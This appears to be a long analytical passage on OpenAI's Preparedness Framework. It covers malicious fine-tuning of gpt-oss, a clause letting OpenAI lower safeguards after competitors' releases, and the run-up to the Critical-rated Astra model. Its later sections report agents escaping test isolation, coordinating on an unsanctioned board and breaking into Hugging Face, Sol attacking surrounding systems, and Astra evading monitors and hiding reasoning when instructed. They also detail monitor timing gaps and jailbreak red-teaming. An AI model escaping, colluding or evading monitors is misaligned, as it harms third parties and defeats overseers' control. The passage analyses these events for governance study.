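Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. OpenAI simulated the attack by training gpt-oss with the methods it uses for its own reasoning models.

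OpenAI made two specialised versions of gpt-oss through what the researchers call malicious fine-tuning. It trained the biology version to search the web and gave it expert material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the model was weakest. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges. OpenAI did not release either version. It made no version for AI self-improvement, because it thought gpt-oss was far from High in that category and that a little extra training would not change this.

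Few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's, so this was a demanding test. But METR (2025), which reviewed the method, pointed out that OpenAI had left out anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publish the new version, which an attacker could then build on.

### What the fine-tuned models could do

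The table compares the biology version with human experts and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Experts' scores | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above the experts | No clear difference |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | About equal to Kimi K2 |
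| Published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (80th percentile) | Below both | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Clearly better than all three |

OpenAI's main comparison was with o3, the closed model it had rated below High that April. The biology version scored one point above o3 on hands-on knowledge and below it on the other three tests. In the model card, which reported results for a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on hands-on knowledge too. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more automated tests, on which fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 scored about the same on average. In its wider assessment, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

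The model answered questions well but was poor at working out why an experiment had failed, and novices would need help with that kind of troubleshooting. OpenAI added that gpt-oss can't process images, which limits its use in a laboratory. This is a weaker argument, because an attacker could pair gpt-oss with a model that can process them.

The cybersecurity version gained very little from its training. On professional-level challenges, its score rose by less than the margin of error and ended three percentage points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. gpt-oss had not been refusing the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. In 74% of attempts, the model didn't try to search the web. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

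An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of solving a challenge within *k* tries as 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*), where *p* is the chance of success on a single try and *α* accounts for the model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. They calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. But someone looking for flaws in open-source code could make them in private, and no provider can limit the number of tries with a downloaded model.

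OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either category, even after this training.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data and early results from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the process. They also had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss with the reviewers' advice in mind.

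The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent. Some of these changes noticeably improved the evidence. OpenAI added the training on faulty laboratory procedures and created the test based on unpublished procedures, which a model could not have seen online. It also reported refusals separately from wrong answers.

OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations:

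- **Let the model choose among several attempts in every test.** OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- **Stop using the test on published laboratory procedures to decide whether a model is High.** The objection was that it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed.
- **Test open and closed models in combination**, to see how well an open model could fill the gaps left by a closed model's refusals. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions that make up most of its tests, so the results would reveal little.

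OpenAI is probably right about what that last experiment would have shown, but the danger remains unmeasured. An attacker could ask a stronger closed model harmless-looking questions and use gpt-oss only for the ones the closed model refuses.

METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's criteria for a High rating. It noted that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on the one about published procedures, so a single test might decide a model's rating. METR asked for clear criteria and the reasons for them. OpenAI listed this recommendation as implemented, but METR considered it only partially addressed. OpenAI had told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose the thresholds or how it had registered them.

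Fine-tuned gpt-oss would have fallen short of at least three of the four biology thresholds that OpenAI published with Astra's results in September 2026. This supports the original conclusion, although OpenAI may have used different thresholds in 2025.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's public account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper from its discussion of the criteria for High. METR said its conclusions did not change.

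### Below the threshold, and little that was new

OpenAI had two arguments for the release: gpt-oss was below High even after malicious fine-tuning, and it added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models.

Under the framework, a model only has to be below High, but that is a weak basis for an irreversible decision unless the model is well below the threshold. If OpenAI underestimates a model it hosts, it can add safeguards later, but it can't add them to copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. Wallace and colleagues listed several ways a real attacker might do better than they did, including larger training sets and better software tools. They also hadn't tried putting back the biology data that had been filtered out.

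In biology, fine-tuned gpt-oss seems to have been close to the High threshold. SecureBio's automated tests put both it and GPT-5 at about the level of o3. OpenAI was about to treat GPT-5 as High in case future updates were more capable, and that reason applies at least as well to a model that anyone can update. But a precautionary High rating meant adding safeguards for GPT-5, while for gpt-oss it would have meant cancelling the release.

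A mistake about the threshold matters less given the comparison with other open-weight models. If gpt-oss was more dangerous than OpenAI thought, attackers could probably have got similar help from Kimi K2 or Qwen 3. The comparison also made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it was, because OpenAI did not fine-tune them and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Still, gpt-oss was clearly better at unpublished laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues also noted that models with similar scores might differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they make things up.

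This comparison would not have been enough without the finding that gpt-oss was below High. Suppose developers take turns releasing open models, each three points better than the last. Each developer can claim to have added very little, but after five releases the best open model is 15 points better and may have crossed the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues warned of this pattern and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well.

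OpenAI first compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, which gpt-oss generally beat. It added Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 to the comparison when they came out during testing. OpenAI's claim that it was not advancing the frontier depended heavily on those two releases. OpenAI did not need the framework's separate rule on dangerous releases by competitors, because it had rated gpt-oss below High.

The two arguments together made a reasonable case for releasing gpt-oss. The first was strong enough by itself for cybersecurity, but OpenAI needed both for biology.

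### Open weights since gpt-oss

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify text according to a developer's own safety rules. TechInformed reported that they were more accurate than the original gpt-oss models in OpenAI's internal tests. The earlier assessment of severe harm probably still holds for them, since an attacker could already build a dangerous version from gpt-oss itself. OpenAI listed no open-weight model among its releases from July to early November 2026.

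OpenAI would find it much harder to make the same case for its newer models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI could not publish the weights of any of them and still meet its own security requirement. It could publish an older or weaker model, but o3 is no longer a good indication of what closed models can do, now that OpenAI has designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

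Wallace and colleagues had expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High. They thought continuing to release such models safely would probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular harmful tasks, along with more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks.

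## May OpenAI lower its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model?

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with other open-weight models, though it had rated gpt-oss below High. If a competitor produces a High or Critical model with poor safeguards, the 2025 framework lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires for its own High or Critical models, subject to three conditions. A separate provision lets OpenAI take competitors' models into account without meeting those conditions.

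### What section 4.3 permits

Section 4.3 of the framework covers marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. It lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust safeguards only in that capability area, so a competitor's biology model with weak safeguards would not justify weaker protections against hacking.

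OpenAI may make the adjustment only if:

- it assesses that doing so does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI could have difficulty confirming that a competitor lacks comparable safeguards. It can test how a public model responds to dangerous requests, but it can't see the competitor's monitoring or how often the competitor bans users. An open-weight model would be easier to judge because it comes with no monitoring.

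The condition about overall risk matters most because, if a competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. But OpenAI assesses that risk itself, and the framework sets no numerical threshold for a meaningful increase in risk. It also does not require OpenAI to restore its old standard if the competitor later fixes or withdraws its model.

An adjustment would change the safeguards OpenAI requires but not the model's rating. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and section 4.3 does not remove that duty. But OpenAI might be able to end the halt sooner by lowering its standard for adequate safeguards.

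### Where press accounts differ from the text

OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if the rival lacks comparable safeguards and OpenAI meets the three conditions. The framework also lets OpenAI release a Critical model whenever its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, whatever its rivals have done. Goldman and Kahn described this too loosely when they reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Their article did not mention the three conditions, and it made a rival's release sound like the only route for a Critical model.

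Goldman and Kahn also quoted a criticized line from OpenAI's announcement, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI listed the conditions for doing so in the next sentence.

When OpenAI adjusts its requirements, the framework rules out only a meaningful increase in overall risk, so OpenAI could accept a small one. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* made the rule sound stricter by reporting that OpenAI could adjust its requirements provided that overall risk did not increase.

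### The baseline-risk provision

Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the capability thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. This review is a routine part of the decision, and the conditions in section 4.3 do not apply to it.

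Suppose the group would normally reject a monitor that catches 95% of dangerous exchanges, but accepts it because a competitor's model already gives the same help. Under section 4.3, OpenAI would have to announce that it had lowered its standard and show that it was still more protective than the competitor. But the group could instead find the monitor sufficient under section 4.2. An outsider would then struggle to tell that the standard had dropped, because the framework has no fixed standard for "sufficiently minimize".

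As a partial check, OpenAI should include any decisive context in what it publishes about a release. That would include a comparison with competitors if it was decisive, though OpenAI may redact it.

OpenAI doesn't have to weaken its safeguards when a competitor's model raises the baseline risk. If attackers could combine that model with OpenAI's, the Safety Advisory Group might ask for stronger safeguards. Still, the change log describes a general "focus on marginal risk" that includes other systems on the market, so OpenAI does not reserve such comparisons for emergencies.

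### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 people a year try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of those who try its model. A competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 20%. Attackers try that model first if they can, and those who fail or can't use it turn to OpenAI's. OpenAI considers lowering its rate from 99% to 95% so that it blocks fewer legitimate researchers.

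| Situation | People helped if OpenAI stops 99% | People helped if OpenAI stops 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 can use the competitor's model | 80.2 | 81.0 |
| Only 10 can use it | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| The competitor has withdrawn it | 1.0 | 5.0 |

When everyone can use the competitor's model, 80 people get help from it, and OpenAI's change adds less than one person to that total. If the model is too expensive for most attackers, or unavailable where they live, the same change raises the total number of people helped by about 40%. OpenAI would still be far more protective than the competitor in both cases, but the adjustment is safe only if the competitor's model is a real substitute for OpenAI's.

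The last row shows the danger of leaving lower safeguards in place. After the competitor withdraws its model, five times as many people get help as under OpenAI's old standard. This could not happen if the competitor's model were open-weight, because nobody could withdraw it.

Suppose attackers try five careful companies in turn instead of just one, and each company stops 99% of them. If each of *n* companies lets through a share *q* of attackers and the attempts are independent, the share of attackers who get help from at least one company is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

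While everyone can use the careless competitor's model, the five companies' safeguards affect only the 20 people it turned away. Each company that lowers its safeguards from 99% to 95% adds less than one person to the total helped, so each could decide that its own change was not meaningful. Once all five have done so, the total rises from 81.0 to 84.5. If the competitor then withdraws its model, the five companies help 22.6 people between them, compared with 4.9 under their old safeguards.

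Real attempts would not be independent, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. But the problem remains if each company assesses only its own change and doesn't have to reverse it.

### The arguments over the clause

Section 4.3 includes OpenAI's argument for the clause. A dangerous release elsewhere would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the risk. Strict safeguards also block some harmless requests. If attackers can easily get the same help from another company, those safeguards mostly hinder legitimate users.

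In cybersecurity, those users include the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) argued that defenders should get advanced AI so they can fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. A careless release by a competitor would make that more urgent.

Critics saw the clause as a way out of OpenAI's commitments. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

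OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than the competitor to avoid such a race. This limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but as the example shows, several companies can lower theirs while each remains well above the worst. Other developers have similar clauses, so the concern is more than theoretical.

Marcus's point about competitive pressure is harder to answer. OpenAI would be most likely to use the clause when a powerful rival product was taking its customers, and its own leaders would decide whether the extra risk was meaningful. The clause is reasonable when the competitor's model is equally capable, easy to obtain and impossible to withdraw. In other cases, the clause would be much more credible if someone outside OpenAI assessed the risk and the adjustment expired unless OpenAI could justify it again.

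### Has OpenAI used it?

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked section 4.3 publicly. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI announces no adjustment and commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The document contains no exception for what competitors have done. OpenAI also promises to publish any material change to the document, with reasons, within 30 days.

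When Astra appeared to be approaching Critical in August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and let them guide the pace of development. That was the opposite of an adjustment under section 4.3. It is much harder to know whether baseline risk has influenced the advisory group's decisions, because OpenAI does not have to announce when the group considers it.

### The 2026 proposal for shared limits

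In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a different solution, in which developers would agree in advance on limits that none of them would cross without adequate safeguards. It had already called in October for "pacing the frontier" through collective action by developers and government intervention. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it was to get all the frontier developers to agree.

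Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that keeping people in control was a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exceeds human abilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

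Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious developers would not fall behind. As an example, they said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Section 4.3 allows OpenAI to respond to a careless competitor by weakening its own safeguards, whereas shared rules would require the competitor to strengthen its safeguards or stop.

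The proposed measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word). OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.69 corresponds to about two.

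OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores on 22 November. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at scores below 0.8. Pachocki expected more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what they would be or whether OpenAI was testing for them.

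This gives a limit on perplexity one advantage over the Preparedness Framework, which tracks only dangers that someone can already describe. Developers could stop at an agreed score before they knew what new dangers a model with a better score might pose. Pachocki suggested that they wait there until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He thought AI-driven research could produce rapid advances in training as soon as 2027, and doubted that monitoring would keep up.

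Measuring every company's models on the same scale would be difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' scores per token. If a model's total uncertainty about a word is 1.2, its average per token is 1.2 when the word is one token but 0.6 when it is two. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to a shared limit than they are.

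Developers could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character, but they would also need to use the same test text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has used its own private code since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the scores could not be compared because each company used its own code.

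Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining, the stage that perplexity measures, might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which they reward a model for good outputs. He thought this could be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same log-perplexity, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit based on perplexity alone would not account for that difference. Pachocki had partly allowed for this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

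Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there were no limits. That criticism is fair for now, because a developer can't break a limit until it has a number. Kaplan went further on compliance checks, suggesting in reply that outside evaluators work inside the companies.

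Some developers might refuse to join even if the shared limit had a number and independent checks. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to keep to the limit alone, and it could still lower its own safeguards under section 4.3 of the 2025 framework.

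## What happened when OpenAI's models reached the High and Critical cybersecurity thresholds?

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Its release led to a legal complaint. Seven months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in any category. In the weeks before that release, OpenAI paused some of its training and announced that it would rewrite the framework.

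### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could reach the High cybersecurity threshold, according to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025). The company was also setting up a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced security practitioners.

Safeguards against hacking are harder to design than safeguards against biological weapons, because many more legitimate users need the same help as attackers. Security teams routinely write exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to show that the flaw is worth fixing. OpenAI therefore considers who is asking as well as what they ask for. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets vetted researchers and defenders get help that OpenAI blocks for everyone else, such as searching for flaws on a large scale or chaining several exploits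 together.

For other users, OpenAI relies on trained refusals, automated classifiers and investigations of suspicious accounts. It strengthened these safeguards with each release after February. For GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers, which check the model's internal activity for warning signs as it writes. If they detect any, the system withholds the answer until a second check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI also used automated attacks to search for universal jailbreaks.

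OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra High for cybersecurity. The models could find flaws and parts of exploits, but OpenAI reported that they could not carry out attacks from start to finish on their own. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered the GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, a step the framework doesn't call for.

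### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in internal hacking tests escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments.

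The framework was poorly designed for this kind of accident. OpenAI's duties depend on a model's rating, and the rating depends on tests of a version that almost never refuses requests. So the most dangerous version of a model may be running before OpenAI has decided which safeguards the model needs.

The 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a High cybersecurity model on a large scale internally. But it is unclear whether a test counts as large-scale use, and the rule is little help if OpenAI underestimates the model, which seems to have happened here. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

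OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using on its public products in July and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protection but had not applied it to its own tests.

Other tests produced similar behaviour on a smaller scale. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. Two of the actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

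### Astra's four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI began slowing its research before it reached any conclusion about Astra. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each piece of work to decide whether to resume it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that members of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference in early August that testing had slowed while they improved security.

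On 6 August, after several days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The model was still in development and had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI announced the finding the next day and said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including during training.

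On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI had previously monitored its models' internal use and its frontier training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. The new system starts with activation classifiers, which check every token the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

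An agent could therefore do damage for up to an hour after the system first detected a problem. That is much better than no monitoring, but hundreds of agents working together can do a lot in an hour.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which is an overstatement, because monitors that use 20 units of computing power for every 100 used by the models account for 17% of the total. OpenAI's estimate also leaves out models that it does not monitor and the computing needed to update a model's parameters. The monitoring was still a substantial expense, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. Anthropic told The Next Web that it did not need to slow down.

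OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

### What the tests found

Astra was far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows results from OpenAI and from Irregular, a security company that tested both models.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
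|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once | Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking through software like that around OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four tries | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |

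Astra also scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated by training data that covered some of the flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

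The most important evidence for the Critical rating came from longer experiments on widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and the usual research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas or steering its work. Astra could use up to 64 additional agents. It broke out of a web browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, Astra started from an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

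Irregular's findings were less clear-cut. Astra successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven challenges in the hardest group. It had web access in OpenAI's experiments but no access to the public internet in Irregular's tests, which may explain part of the difference.

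The exploit test for Critical refers to many hardened systems, but OpenAI described success against only one browser and one operating system, so the rating involved some extrapolation. Extrapolating was a reasonable precaution, because a model that can break each of these in less than two days without advice can probably break others.

### OpenAI's case for releasing Astra

OpenAI considered two ways that Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user might direct it to attack a hardened system, or it might carry out an attack that nobody asked for. The worst outcomes OpenAI considered included an exploit that spreads by itself between computers, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system that causes billions of dollars in damage.

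OpenAI's first defence against malicious users was to make the model harder to jailbreak. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, which left far fewer of these attacks for the other safeguards to stop. The set was deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks automatically. One part of the search used about 200,000 GPU hours just to run the model under attack. The search found new ways to get the model's help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden help while leaving the model able to do the work.

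Stopping malicious users without stopping defenders was more difficult. In its normal configuration, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for an exploit to prove that a flaw was real. In Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI initially offered the advanced version to a small group of testers. Preventing misuse depends heavily on vetting those users and protecting their accounts, since anyone who takes over an approved account gets most of the same help.

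The evidence on unauthorised actions was more mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident. The model could either work on its task or attack the systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had rejected one of its commands. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misalignment about half as many times as Sol.

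However, a model may behave better when it detects a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to say that an absence of failures did not show that Astra was reliable in other settings. It also clarified how the test based on Hugging Face related to Astra's training.

OpenAI's monitors were supposed to catch misbehaviour that training had not prevented, but Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra would do this unprompted. The monitors also check a model's actions, but they had still become less dependable as a backup in case the alignment tests were wrong.

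The monitors ran alongside Astra, so the model could do some harm before they intervened. They also could not automatically pause certain requests from outside developers, because the system couldn't link those requests into one conversation.

OpenAI's safeguards for the first Critical model were clearly stronger than those it had used for Sol. It is much harder to judge whether they were strong enough, because the framework had no standard to compare them with.

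### Did OpenAI halt development?

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that rule expecting to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when it designated and released Astra.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing once a model reached Critical, to work out further protections. Fortune also reported that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

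However, the two-week pause does not seem to have been a response to the rule. OpenAI said on 1 September that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen its training infrastructure. In August, the company had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so its account was not entirely consistent. The action that best fits the rule is the pause OpenAI announced on 7 August, which covered Astra work that did not meet its new requirements.

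OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time.

| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training | After the incident | After two weeks |
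| Internal Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August | As each piece of work met them |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | No date given |

OpenAI said it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The larger runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so delaying them probably had little effect on the model it released in September.

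Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when the duty to halt began. OpenAI could argue that the duty began on 1 September, when it concluded that Astra was Critical, and that it had no reason to halt because it had new safeguards and security requirements in place by then. But it would be strange if the rule didn't apply during the weeks of testing needed to confirm that a model is Critical, since the model may be just as dangerous during that time. In biology, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence. If it applied the same caution to Critical, the duty began on 7 August.

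OpenAI's later statements show that at least part of its standard was unfinished while smaller-scale work on Astra continued. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident. In September, it said it had held back larger runs while it "established higher bars" for their training environments. OpenAI could also argue that it had a standard by 7 August, because it was already separating the Astra work that met its requirements from the work that did not, but these statements make that argument less convincing.

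OpenAI probably did not do what the rule's wording required, but it served much of the rule's purpose by slowing development at considerable cost and strengthening its safeguards before continuing. A complete halt might even have been counterproductive, because researchers need to run a model to test its alignment and safeguards. The 2023 framework allowed work that made a Critical model safer to continue. The halt rule in the 2025 framework does not repeat that exception, but OpenAI acted as if the exception still applied when it gave priority to moving safety work into the new secure environments.

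The 2023 framework gives an example in which OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity and stops training, with up to six months to prepare. With Astra, OpenAI issued a public warning a few days after the first worrying results, even though it had been rating models High since February.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz's review of the first version, welcomed its separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further. Under that version, OpenAI could have released Astra only if safeguards brought its risk down to Medium. Astra might have met that requirement, because it completed so few exploit tasks in its normal configuration.

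### The Critical standard and who judged it

OpenAI published a lot about its new safeguards, but no standard that outsiders could use to judge whether they were sufficient. In September, it wrote that safeguards for a Critical model must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits or carrying out attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain dangerous unauthorised actions by the model. These aims are sensible, but OpenAI did not specify how many jailbreaks could succeed, or how long staff could take to contain an agent, before the safeguards would fail the standard.

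The security requirements were more concrete. OpenAI required stronger isolation for systems that run model-written code, and designed its networks so that breaking into one system would not be enough to reach the internet. It also encrypted saved copies of Astra, limited access to them, and required new models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. An auditor could check many of these measures, but OpenAI did not report that anyone outside the company had done so before it restarted the large training run.

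According to OpenAI's system card, the Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient for the public release, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. OpenAI said that the new requirements were in place for the restart on 28 August, but did not say who had approved it. The board's role in these decisions was oversight. The decisions came shortly after a reported reorganisation of the staff who assess such risks.

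Axios questioned whether the temporary pause in August would be enough to solve the underlying problem. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the company Every, told Axios that OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem seemed "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought".

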